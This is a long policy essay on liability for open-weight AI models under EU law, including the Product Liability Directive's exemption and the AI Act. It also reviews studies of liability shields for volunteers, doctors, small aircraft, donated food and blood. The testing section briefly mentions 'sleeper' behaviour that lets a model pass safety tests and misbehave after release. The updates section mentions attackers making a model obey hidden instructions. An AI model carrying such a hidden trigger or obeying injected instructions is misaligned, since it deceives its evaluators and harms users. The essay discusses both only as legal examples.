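Businesses that use an exempt developer's model usually remain liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this is not enough when several parties could each reduce the harm, because any party not exposed to liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare developer liability with operator liability and find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI systems. Exempting developers is therefore easier to defend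 if the businesses using a model can detect its faults than if only the developer could have prevented them.

### Imperfect courts

In the example, negligence does well partly because the court never makes mistakes. If the court wrongly held a developer that took ordinary care liable after more than 30% of accidents, publishing with ordinary care would cost the developer more than the 5 it gains, and it would withhold the model, as it would under strict liability. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* finds that even slight errors, equally likely to favour either side, substantially distort how much care people take.

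A court might also set the standard too high. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers can always protect a closed model more robustly than an open-weight one. If courts measured reasonable care by the safeguards on closed models, they would in effect demand extreme care or more. Extreme care costs 6, so the developer would not publish. Negligence keeps its advantage over strict liability only if courts ask what a careful developer of open-weight models would do.

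Under strict liability, a court does not have to judge how much care was taken. Shavell notes in his survey that negligence gives people no reason to take precautions that a court cannot see, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Many of a developer's precautions are like this, for example how thoroughly its staff read the training data or whether they follow up an odd test result. Under strict liability, the developer gains from every precaution that prevents an accident, whether or not a court could see it. This is the best economic argument against replacing strict liability with negligence for developers that can pay damages and would publish anyway.

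Lawsuits also cost a dollar or more in lawyers, courts and the parties' own time for every dollar that victims receive, according to estimates in Shavell's survey. This money is well spent if the threat of a lawsuit leads people to take care. But a strictly liable developer with assets of 150 takes no care even under that threat, so suing it compensates the victim a little but does not prevent harm.

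Liability can also influence the evidence that developers create. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) concludes that the best liability rule for medical AI ranges from strict liability to none, depending on what a court can establish from the surviving records. Developers can design their systems with those records in mind.

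## Legal analysis: testing, documents, licence limits and updates

Courts consider separately how thoroughly a developer tested a model, what it wrote down, which uses it forbade and whether it kept supplying updates, whereas economists often treat the developer's care as a single quantity. Each of these decisions can help or hurt the developer, depending on whether the developer is strictly liable under the European Union's Product Liability Directive or is exempt from it and faces only negligence claims under national law.

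### Testing

Not knowing about a defect does not protect a commercial developer from liability. Under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) of the Directive, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Recital 52 defines that knowledge as the most advanced accessible, whatever the company itself knew. If a model overlooks kidney disease when it recommends painkillers, anyone could have discovered this by asking it a few medical questions, so the defence fails even if the developer never asked any.

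The defence is more useful for flaws that no known test reveals. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes "sleeper" behaviour, which someone can hide in a model so that the model passes safety tests and misbehaves only after release. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and a developer that had run every established test and found nothing would have good evidence that the flaw was undiscoverable. Individual member states may withdraw the defence for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

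A developer can also use test records to show that somebody else caused the defect. Article 11(1)(c) protects a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after release. If the developer's records show that the original weights gave safe advice to patients with kidney disease but the version in the health app did not, whoever fine-tuned the model in between probably caused the defect.

But the same records can help the patient. Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This includes new documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by admitting only a few people to a hearing. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes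 under Article 10(2)(a) that the product is defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The law firm Freshfields warns that courts could order companies to disclose source code under Article 9. Open-weight developers have often published their code already, so they have more reason to worry about training data and unpublished test results.

A developer that never tested its model has no results to disclose, and Article 10(2)(a) does not penalise it for that. Under strict liability, however, not testing gives the developer only a small advantage, because the court judges the product and the patient does not need to prove what the developer knew. With open weights, the patient's expert can also download the same version and test it. An internal report would save the expert time and might explain how the error arose, but the patient can often win without it.

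Other presumptions further reduce what a supplier gains by staying silent. A court presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. Recital 47 bases this second presumption mainly on similar cases, and there are few so far for AI. Under recital 30, a court may even find a product defective without proof that the product itself has a defect, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital is aimed at products such as life-sustaining medical devices. But every download of a model version is an identical copy, so if courts extended the rule to models, one successful claim could make all later claims about that version easier.

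These disclosure rules and presumptions do not apply to exempt developers, but what they knew matters in a negligence case. Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a company that redistributes a software library with a security flaw. A court could reasonably find the company negligent if it clearly knew about the flaw and did not install the available fix. The table applies this reasoning to a model that overlooks kidney disease and injures a patient.

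| What the developer did before release | Commercial developer under the Directive | Exempt developer under negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| Did not test | Liable if the model is defective | Liable if a careful developer would have tested and so prevented the injury |
| Found the error and kept quiet | Liable if the model is defective, which the test report helps to prove | In the weakest position, because the report proves that it knew |
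| Found the error and warned users | Still liable if the model is defective despite the warning | Probably not liable if the warning was adequate |

An exempt developer therefore gains legally from testing only if it will act on the results. A laboratory that could not afford to retrain its model might prefer not to know about its flaws, especially while courts have not settled which tests a careful laboratory runs. The temptation to avoid testing should be modest for ordinary errors, since adding a warning to a model card takes almost no effort. It is stronger for flaws so serious that a responsible laboratory would have to cancel the release.

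Victims may also struggle to obtain an exempt developer's test report. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), so national procedural rules decide whether the victim gets the report.

### Documentation

Under Recital 31, commercial developers cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a model card that warns of possible errors on every subject is of little use to them. More specific documentation can affect whether a court finds a defect, because the court must consider the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use.

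Recital 46 defines foreseeable use broadly, to include the use the manufacturer's information describes, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A model card can change only the first of these. If a laboratory publishes a model for reading X-rays and labels it a research tool, the label may substantially narrow the foreseeable use, since few people would run such a model at home. A label on a general chat model that rules out medical advice narrows it much less, because people predictably ask chatbots about their medicines.

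Documentation can also raise expectations. If a model card advertises high scores on medical exams, a claimant can argue that the public was entitled to expect sound medical answers. A developer that publishes its best results and leaves out its failures may be worse off in court than one that publishes both.

The word "lawful" could also matter for testing for criminal misuse, because a developer could argue that a criminal who uses its model to write malware is not making foreseeable use of it. The definition appears in a passage about obvious malfunctions, so courts may not apply it elsewhere. If they do, such testing will bring even a commercial developer little legal benefit, because the developer would seldom have been liable for that misuse under the Directive. However, under recital 55, a developer stays fully liable if a criminal attacks the model itself by exploiting a vulnerability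 that made the product defective.

Detailed instructions help the developer more in a dispute between companies, where it may want to blame the design of the finished product. Suppose the model card told integrators to check a user's medical history before passing on advice about medicines, and the app company ignored this. The developer would then have a good argument that the app's design was at fault.

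A clear warning is the cheapest protection available to an exempt developer. It can help show that the developer took reasonable care, even if the claimant never accepted the licence and is not bound by its disclaimer.

A commercial developer also has reasons to keep its records for a long time. Victims can generally bring claims for ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. During that time, the developer may need to prove what its model could do on the day of release. But the AI Act does not require developers of ordinary open models to keep such records, because it waives technical documentation for those below the systemic-risk threshold. A court can presume a defect when a company breaks a mandatory safety rule, but a patient could not cite missing test records as a breach of the AI Act.

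The waiver also covers the documentation that providers would otherwise prepare for integrators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that documentation includes the origin and curation of the data used for training, testing and validation. An open developer still has to publish the summary of its training content. Besides the weights and the architecture, it only has to give users information on the model's capabilities and limitations, the inputs and outputs it handles, and the instructions and tools needed to build it into a system.

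Many developers use their documentation to assign responsibility instead. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found 1,012 model cards on Hugging Face that mention the AI Act. About 94% of these contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. Some declared the model compliant without explaining how, and others made users responsible for following the law. A commercial developer cannot use such a statement against an injured person, because Article 15 of the Directive forbids limiting liability by contract.

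### Licence limits

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers often put limits on use into the licence, which makes them legally binding. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are built around such limits. In a hypothetical example from Gagnon and colleagues, such a licence for a model that identifies bacterial diseases might forbid users to rely on the model alone when they diagnose a patient.

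A limit like this may take a model outside the definition of free and open-source software. Recital 14 of the Directive describes licences that let anyone run the software, with no exception for dangerous uses. RAIL terms are also incompatible with the Open Source AI Definition, an industry standard, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). A court would probably exclude a research-only licence from Article 2(2), and might exclude one that only bans clinical use.

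A supplier that is truly non-commercial loses little by this, because it never placed the model on the market and can still rely on Article 11(1)(a). The main disadvantage is that a university in this position has to prove its non-commercial status as a defendant under the Directive, and the court could order it to disclose its test results before deciding whether it is non-commercial. A cautious licence could therefore make a lawsuit longer and more expensive, but it should not make the university liable.

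A commercial developer is already outside the exemption, so restricting use does not weaken its position under the Directive, but does not help it much either. A ban on medical use, for example, is part of how the developer presents the model, but a court would give it little weight if people predictably ignore it.

Under the AI Act, restricting a model's licence can add to the provider's legal duties. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety limits in an open-source licence, which might include a ban on unsupervised clinical diagnosis, but a provider that chooses a research-only licence loses the open-source exemption and must meet the documentation duties. A university that acts wholly outside commercial activity has none of these duties. But if its status is doubtful, perhaps because it sells some access to the model, it may need the open-source exemption to avoid them, and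 would lose that protection by choosing a research-only licence.

This creates an odd incentive, because a developer that limits its model to research out of caution takes on more paperwork than one that allows almost any use. The extra paperwork has some value, since it includes a record of tests and results that the more permissive developer does not have to keep.

The Directive and the AI Act also conflict over modified versions. Under Article 4(5) of the Directive, a manufacturer controls modifications it authorises, so a commercial developer could try to limit its liability by forbidding users to remove the model's safeguards, then arguing that it never authorised the version that caused the harm. But the Commission's guidelines require an open licence to let anyone alter the model freely. They allow safety limits on where people use a model but contain no similar allowance for limits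 on how people change it. A developer could therefore lose the exemption under the AI Act by including the licence clause that would best protect it under the Directive.

### Updates and control

The Directive also treats a product as under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else. This matters only for dangers that appear after release, because a commercial developer is liable anyway for errors that were in the model at release. For example, a company could publish a model in 2027, and attackers could discover a new way in 2029 to make it obey hidden instructions.

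If the company no longer controls the model by then, it can argue that the defect arose after release. If the company still controls the model, Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect lies in the software or in the lack of an update needed for safety. The company can still use the development-risk defence, but control weakens it because, under recital 52, courts look at what people could have discovered during the whole period of control. Knowledge that became available in 2029 might therefore count against the company. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concludes that manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise only after a product reaches the market.

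It is unclear whether a developer keeps control of weights that others have downloaded. On a broad reading it does, because it can upload a corrected version at any time and Article 4(5) requires only the ability to supply updates. On a narrow reading, it keeps control only if an update can reach the product. According to Gagnon and colleagues, this is difficult for open models because the sharing platforms have no effective "kill switch" and copied models send no data back to their developers. They also note that users copy and modify each other's versions, and that the maintainers of a version in the middle of the chain may have abandoned it.

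Recital 51 supports a reading between these two. It excludes liability where the supply or installation of an update is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner does not install it. A developer would then have to offer a fix but would not be liable to people who ignored it. This reading is also disputable, because retraining can change a model so much that the result is arguably a new product, and under Article 7(3) a better product does not by itself make the older one defective.

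If courts accept this intermediate reading, the law rewards a commercial developer for publishing fixes. Recital 51 states that the Directive creates no duty to supply updates, but Freshfields expects the rules on control to have much the same effect. A company could not easily escape liability by abandoning its model, because the test is whether it could supply an update. A large company that still has its training data and computers can do so even if it has disbanded the team, though a start-up that has lost both the data and the computers probably cannot.

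An exempt developer has no such reason to maintain its model. Depending on national law, it might still be negligent if it learns of a serious danger and tells nobody. But a university that has moved on to other projects will learn of fewer dangers.

Withdrawing a model is less effective than correcting it. In April 2024 Microsoft released WizardLM 2 under a standard open-source licence and soon deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not revoke the licence. If this happened to a commercial model covered by the Directive, the deletion would not end the developer's liability for the copies. It should not be treated as an admission that the model was defective either, because under recital 34 a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

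Gagnon and colleagues propose "modifiable" licences for such cases. A developer could require everyone to move to a new version, add limits on use, or revoke the licence. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply, and each user would pass the notice on to others. Gagnon and colleagues present this as a way for developers to manage their liability, and it would strengthen a developer's position against a company that knowingly kept using a revoked model.

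For a commercial developer under the Directive, however, the proposal could backfire. Reserving the right to force updates makes it harder for the developer to argue that the model has left its control. A revocable licence may also not count as open source, so the developer could lose the AI Act exemption in exchange for a right it has no technical means of enforcing. The Free Software Foundation holds that software is not free if its developer can revoke the licence without any wrongdoing by the user.

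### Integrators and their demands

An integrator shares liability for a model's defects with a commercial developer, but bears it alone if the developer is exempt. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) praises this arrangement because it protects individual developers and researchers without shielding the companies that profit from their work.

In theory, the exemption should lead integrators to demand evidence of safety. In the economic example, a model developed with ordinary care causes an expected harm of 10. If a commercial developer and an integrator shared the damages equally, the integrator would expect to pay 5. With an equally safe model from an exempt developer, it would expect to pay all 10. The integrator should therefore prefer the commercial model unless the exempt one is better or comes with test results that help it prevent accidents. This gives an exempt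 laboratory that wants businesses to use its model a reason to test and document it, even though the laboratory cannot be liable under the Directive.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because open licences usually exclude liability towards the people who accept them. A commercial developer could rely on this exclusion when an integrator asks it to share the damages. The Directive allows small software companies to agree on such a waiver, but does not expressly settle whether a large company can do the same through a standard licence. If it can, an integrator may bear the whole loss whether or not the model's developer is commercial.

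Integrators also have little power over a laboratory that charges nothing and has no contract with them. Some may find it easier to test the weights themselves than to ask the laboratory, and they can test how the model behaves in the finished product, which the laboratory could not have known.

A lawsuit against the integrator does not necessarily lead to disclosure of the laboratory's results either. Article 9 covers evidence that the defendant holds, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The patient who sues the app company may therefore be unable to obtain the university's unpublished test report, and the app company may be unable to obtain it for its own defence.

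There is little evidence on what integrators request. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched public discussions on Hugging Face, where users can question a model's developer, and found only 41 that mention the AI Act. Users alleged a violation in fifteen of these, but one user started ten of the fifteen. Four of the other five concerned licences or copyright. According to one dataset card, an undocumented collection of text is "unusable without an audit" under most companies' purchasing policies. These findings suggest that businesses may care about documents, but perhaps more about copyright than about dangerous behaviour. Integrators may also have made requests privately, and the search would have missed safety questions that did not name the Act.

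Nobel and colleagues would strengthen the demand with a "duty to inquire" for those who use open models. A company building a low-risk product would only have to read the documentation, while one building a high-risk product would have to evaluate the model more thoroughly. Anyone who ignored a risk described in the model card could face greater liability. Standard risk labels would make these warnings easier to find.

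This would make good documentation more useful, but if ignoring a published warning increases a company's liability, the company may prefer a model whose developer has published none. A court could prevent this by treating missing documentation as a warning. Under the Directive the problem hardly arises, because the integrator is liable for a defective model whether or not it read the model card.

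### Models without an integrator

If someone is injured by a model they downloaded and ran on their own computer, they can claim directly from the developer if it is a company that published the model commercially. If the developer is exempt, there may be nobody to claim from under the Directive, and no company that had a reason to test the model on the developer's behalf. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial actors incentives but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. Liability also leaves non-commercial accidents unaddressed.

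The makers of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which have made it much easier to run models locally, might sometimes be liable when a model's non-commercial supplier is exempt. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television advertised as including a video app. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the app even though the buyer has to download it from another company. By analogy, a company that sells a program for running models could be liable for a university's model if it presents that model as part of the program. It would not be liable merely because its program can open the model's file. Recital 18 also excludes liability for simply recommending certain brands, so a list of suggested models would probably not make the company liable.

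Without such a company, the injured user has to prove negligence. The exempt developer's model card matters most in this situation, because there is no integrator between the developer and the person at risk. A specific warning about kidney disease could prevent the injury, or defeat the claim if the user ignored it. But a program that downloads models from a menu may never show the user the card. The warning helps even less if the user harms someone else, such as a neighbour to whom they pass on the model's medical advice. The neighbour could sue the user or the laboratory for negligence, but perhaps neither was careless.

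## Statistical studies: shields for volunteers, donors and doctors

Nobody has yet measured how a liability exemption changes what AI developers do. But American legislators have shielded many other groups from lawsuits, and researchers have studied the effects on volunteers, doctors and the makers of small aircraft. They have done less research on the laws covering donated food and blood, which Choi regards as a sensible compromise that open-source software could follow.

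### Volunteers

Between 1984 and 1997, 29 states and the District of Columbia passed laws protecting volunteers in general from some lawsuits. Congress extended similar protection to the remaining states with the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997. Under the federal act, an injured person cannot sue a volunteer for ordinary negligence but can still sue for gross negligence or for a car accident. The volunteer's organisation usually stays liable, much as an integrator does when it uses an exempt developer's model. The volunteer laws give more protection than the EU's exemption, which still allows negligence claims.

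Horwitz and Mead (2009), in *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished*, compared volunteering with and without legal immunity for volunteers, using seven national surveys from 1988 to 2001 that covered 19,132 adults in total. Where volunteers had immunity, 57% of adults reported volunteering in the past year, compared with 48% elsewhere. The gap remained at about 7.5 to 9 percentage points after adjustments for income, education, religion, family and the state's economy. Horwitz and Mead estimated that the extra volunteering was worth roughly $4.4 billion a year.

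This large correlation is sensitive to the method. The table gives the estimated difference in volunteering, in percentage points, compared with no immunity.

| Comparison | Immunity for ordinary negligence | Immunity for more serious fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for personal and state characteristics | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| Also adjusted for the survey year | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Adjusted for lasting differences between states | +5.2 | +0.4 |

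Only the estimates in the first row are statistically significant. Volunteering was unusually high in the 2001 survey, when the federal act already covered nearly everyone, so the first row may partly reflect a change over time unrelated to immunity. Horwitz and Mead reply that immunity and survey year overlap so closely that adjusting for the year would also hide any real effect. They also found that volunteering tended to rise after a state adopted immunity, regardless of the year.

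The federal act allows a cleaner test because in 1997 it changed the law mainly in states that had no immunity of their own. Volunteering did not increase more in those states than in the others. Publicity about the act may have encouraged people everywhere, but we would also expect this result if immunity had no effect.

If immunity did attract volunteers, it probably did so by calming an exaggerated fear. Horwitz and Mead found only 60 cases against volunteers who were not directors in 40 years of written court decisions. Most concerned matters that the acts do not cover, such as car accidents or sexual abuse, and just seven alleged simple negligence. In a 1988 Gallup survey, 16% of nonprofit directors said they had withheld their services for fear of liability, though only 2% had ever been sued. AI developers might likewise withdraw models over claims that nobody would bring. But an exaggerated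 fear is also a reason to try other remedies before immunity. Horwitz and Mead suggest accurate information about the risk, insurance, or a promise from the organisation to pay any damages.

The study measures whether people volunteered, not how careful they were. Volunteers with immunity may have injured more people, fewer or the same number, and Horwitz and Mead warn that nobody can judge the laws without knowing which. A 1986 survey provides limited evidence on how liability affects care. It covered 2,532 leaders of companies, nonprofits and public bodies, most of which could afford lawyers and insurance. Only 6% reported that a director had resigned over liability and 8% that a candidate had declined a seat, while more had adopted new procedures in response, such as better reporting to the board.

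The fear that companies will move their releases into separate foundations also has a precedent. Horwitz and Mead report that some nonprofits reorganised after the state laws passed, separating their risky activities from their assets and leaving victims with nothing to collect. They cite tax rulings that approved such reorganisations, which prove that they happened but not how often.

### Doctors and hospitals

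Hospitals record injuries, so researchers can study care directly. Many American states cap the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering. If the threat of damages makes doctors careful, avoidable injuries should rise once a cap takes effect.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. The study compares hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with those in 26 states that did not. Engstrom (2015), in *Big Data and Deterrence*, reviews an earlier version, in which a broad range of preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps, but deaths did not noticeably rise. The injuries increased gradually, so studies that looked only at the first years after a cap may have missed the increase.

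The data come from hospital bills, which leave out many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in the five states could be responsible. The effect is also surprisingly large, since lawsuits put little pressure on doctors even without a cap. Engstrom points out that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, insurance covers most of the damages, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on the doctor's own record.

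Most other studies have found no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals at greater risk of lawsuits provide better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link, and none of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found one. Results were more mixed for other measures. Five of 12 studies of the kind of injury that Zabinski and Black counted found a link in at least some analyses.

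*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, argues that the review pooled very different measures of liability, from subtle changes in state law to insurance premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no effect. It also says that doctors know little about the law and do not respond to actual differences in their legal risk. If so, a change in the law may be a poor measure of the pressure doctors feel.

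Caps on damages for pain and suffering seem to have a clearer effect on supply. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) assess more than 100 findings and conclude that these caps increase the number of doctors in some circumstances, without generally harming patients. This is the pattern the protection hypothesis predicts. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members stand to gain from caps, paid for the review. Courtemanche and Garuccio also acknowledge that studies of state laws are often imprecise, so a study without a significant result may have missed a real effect.

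A cap only reduces what a negligent doctor has to pay. American military hospitals come closer to a full exemption, because active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent treatment there. Family members treated there can sue, and so can soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups, using base hospital closures that moved patients into civilian care. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

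Some of the care that liability produces may therefore be wasted. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order a scan that will look good in court but won't help the patient. An AI developer could likewise run well-known safety tests that its model is sure to pass and neglect obscure ones that might reveal a problem.

The standard of care the law sets for doctors may matter more than the damages they pay for falling short of it. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but they found no decline in quality after states capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor. Exempt AI developers still face negligence claims, so by analogy, clearly stating which tests a careful laboratory runs could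 improve safety work at developers where it is poor, even if the exemption stays.

However, studies of doctors may understate the effect of a liability shield in other fields. Doctors need a licence, work where colleagues can see them, and meet the people they might hurt. A laboratory that publishes a model for free may have none of these reasons to be careful, so removing liability could have a larger effect there than in medicine.

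### Small aircraft

Studies of liability usually have trouble separating the maker's care from the user's, because a new rule changes both. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 avoided this problem. It ended manufacturers' liability for small, non-commercial aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, Beech and Piper had built planes since around 1930, many of which were still flying, and before the act owners could sue over any of them. The act immediately ended that right for about 65% of the country's small planes.

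In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok studied what happened to planes as they passed the age limit. A manufacturer can change almost nothing about a plane's design when the plane turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the owners and pilots. They sampled 20,000 aircraft from the federal register for 1982 to 2003. Half of the sampled aircraft had been in an accident, and they gave these less weight because they were overrepresented.

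A rough comparison of older and younger planes suggested that the act had reduced the chance of an accident by 38%. With better controls, the estimate was about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's own summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners retired old planes and flew a little less, especially at night. Pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Accidents without a mechanical cause, which pilots can do most to prevent, fell notably.

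This supports the idea that integrators will test a model more thoroughly if they cannot pass the damages on to its developer. But pilots risk their own lives and know a good deal about flying, whereas a patient who asks a health app about back pain cannot inspect the model. Part of the gain also came from pilots flying less, and people who use AI models less lose any benefit they would have got from them.

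The study cannot show whether an exemption makes manufacturers careless, because its method assumes that their level of care stays the same. The 1994 act also left them liable for a plane's first 18 years, so they still had a strong reason to design it well. A commercial-status exemption is a much stronger shield than a time limit like the one for aircraft, because it applies from the day of release, when the developer has just made all its decisions about testing.

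Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, looked at the years before the act. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to the industry's liability costs, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

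This is the best statistical evidence for the protection hypothesis because it finds that strict liability made people less safe. An equivalent for AI would be a careful laboratory that stops publishing models, leaving its users to keep an outdated model or choose one fine-tuned by a hobbyist. The estimate is probably too high if anything besides liability reduced sales, and there was a deep recession in the early 1980s. Aircraft makers were also paying out on hundreds of lawsuits a year, while no open-weight developer has yet faced a claim under the new Directive.

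### Drivers, directors and other defendants

*Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) brings together earlier reviews of whether liability prevents harm. The evidence is inconclusive in six of the seven fields it lists.

The research on car accidents is typical. Some places have introduced no-fault insurance, under which victims claim from an insurer and careless drivers are no longer liable for the damage covered. Six studies found that this increased fatal accidents by 2% to 15%, five found no effect, and no study found that it made roads safer.

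There is much less evidence on product liability, the field closest to the Directive. It comes from a 1992 review that covered only two studies, with mixed results. Van Rooij and Brownlee also note that most research examines what happens when liability falls, not when it rises. Few results therefore apply directly to what would happen if the EU abolished its exemption.

The one field with clear results is the liability of company directors to their shareholders. Directors whose companies insure them against shareholder lawsuits take more risks. For example, their companies overpay for other firms more often. Van Rooij and Brownlee treat this as evidence that liability deters risk-taking, but companies choose how much insurance to buy, and managers who already plan to take risks may want more of it.

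Liability may often fail to deter because claims are too rare. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe a laboratory experiment in which students could contribute to a common good and claim damages from players who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not sustain cooperation. Cooperation improved only when claims were very likely to go ahead or damages were tripled. Claims over downloaded models are likely to be rare too, because the harm is hard to trace.

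### Donated food

California shielded food donors from liability in 1977, and other states followed. The federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996 set a national minimum. It protects people and businesses that in good faith give apparently wholesome food to a nonprofit organisation, and it protects the nonprofit too. It does not cover gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Commercial donors such as supermarket chains get the same protection as households.

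Operation Food Search's donor guide, *Donation Liability Protection*, reproduces the definition of gross negligence, which requires the donor to know at the time that its conduct is likely to harm someone. A donor that knowingly gives away a contaminated batch loses its protection, but one that never checked the batch may still be protected. On its own, this rule discourages testing more than an ordinary negligence standard does, because an injured person cannot win by showing that a careful donor would have checked.

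Other rules make up for some of this. Under the *Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act*, as published by FindLaw, a donor of defective food stays protected only if it tells the nonprofit about the defect and the nonprofit agrees to bring the food up to standard and knows how to do so. State and local health regulations still apply, so inspectors can act before anyone falls ill. The Directive's exemption for open-source software has no comparable condition on protection.

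The University of Arkansas School of Law's *Legal Guide To Food Recovery* (2013) reports, after a thorough search, that lawsuits over donated food are extremely rare. The guide attributes this partly to the breadth of the liability shield and partly to the sympathy that juries would feel for people who feed the hungry. Someone with food poisoning may also not know which meal caused it, or may be too poor to hire a lawyer. The rarity of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the food is safe.

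It is also unclear whether the act increased donations. Network for Public Health Law's *Food Loss and Waste Snapshot of Food Donation Laws* (2024) reports that liability was still among the biggest barriers to donating in a 2016 survey of manufacturers, retailers and restaurants, 20 years after the act passed. Many businesses had never heard of the act. Congress told the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in 2018 to publicise it, and amended it in 2022. ReFED's *Federal Liability Protection*, a policy guide updated in May 2026, reports that many companies still cite fear of liability as a primary reason not to give. Some of them may give liability as the reason because it sounds better than the cost of sorting and transport.

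*Estimating the Impact of Local Food Prices on Donations to Food Pantries* (2023) finds that grocers donate less food, and of lower quality, when prices rise. It also notes that little research exists on what determines the supply of donations. Any growth in donations since 1996 could therefore have several causes. The lesson for open-weight models is that an exemption will not persuade developers to publish if they have not heard of it or do not trust it.

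A liability shield is safer for donated food than for model weights. A bad batch can hurt only the people who eat it, and any leftovers are soon thrown away, while a flawed model can spread without limit and stay in use for years. Food banks often know which shop supplied a product and can warn the people who collected it. The large donors also sell the same food to paying customers, to whom they remain fully liable, so their ordinary safety checks protect the people who receive donations too. A university that publishes a model and sells nothing has no paying customers to whom it would remain liable.

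### Donated blood

The American rules on blood resemble the EU's exemption more closely, because they bar strict liability but leave negligence claims in place. In *Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital* (1954), New York's highest court treated a transfusion as part of a medical service, not a sale. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970) and held a hospital strictly liable for blood that carried hepatitis. The Illinois legislature soon overrode the decision, and nearly every state now has a law shielding blood suppliers. These laws generally protect commercial suppliers too, including companies that make medicines from paid donors' plasma.

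In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood gave donors a reason to hide their illnesses. Many American hospitals then bought blood from people who needed the money. Results at the National Institutes of Health's hospital supported him. In the 1960s, about a third of its heart surgery patients caught hepatitis from transfusions. In 1970 the hospital switched to unpaid donors and began testing blood for hepatitis B, and the rate fell to about a tenth of patients. Because the hospital made both changes at once, the figures do not show how much each contributed.

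Since 1978 federal rules have required blood labels to state whether the donor was paid, which helped hospitals avoid paid blood without any change in liability. Payment now seems less dangerous. A review of field studies by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, published in *Science* in 2013, found that modest rewards such as gift cards usually attracted more donors without a detectable loss of safety.

Even in the 1960s, blood from unpaid donors was safer for a reason that does not apply to AI. Donors know things about their own health that a blood bank cannot easily discover, and unpaid donors have less reason to lie about them. A laboratory that charges nothing for its model does not know more about the model's flaws as a result, and it may have less money to look for them.

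The economist Reuben Kessel (1974) thought Titmuss had blamed the wrong cause. In *Transfused Blood, Serum Hepatitis, and the Coase Theorem*, he argued that blood banks accepted risky donors because they did not have to pay for the infections, and that strict liability would have led them to seek out healthy donors, paid or unpaid.

This criticism became more serious with AIDS. About half of Americans with haemophilia caught HIV, mostly from clotting products made from pooled plasma. In *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that manufacturers could have developed heat treatment against hepatitis before 1980, and that this would have prevented many of the HIV infections. Critics of the shields argue that strict liability for hepatitis would have given the companies a reason to develop it sooner. That is plausible but hard to prove. Many doctors and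 patients accepted hepatitis in exchange for an effective medicine, and regulators did not insist on a safer one.

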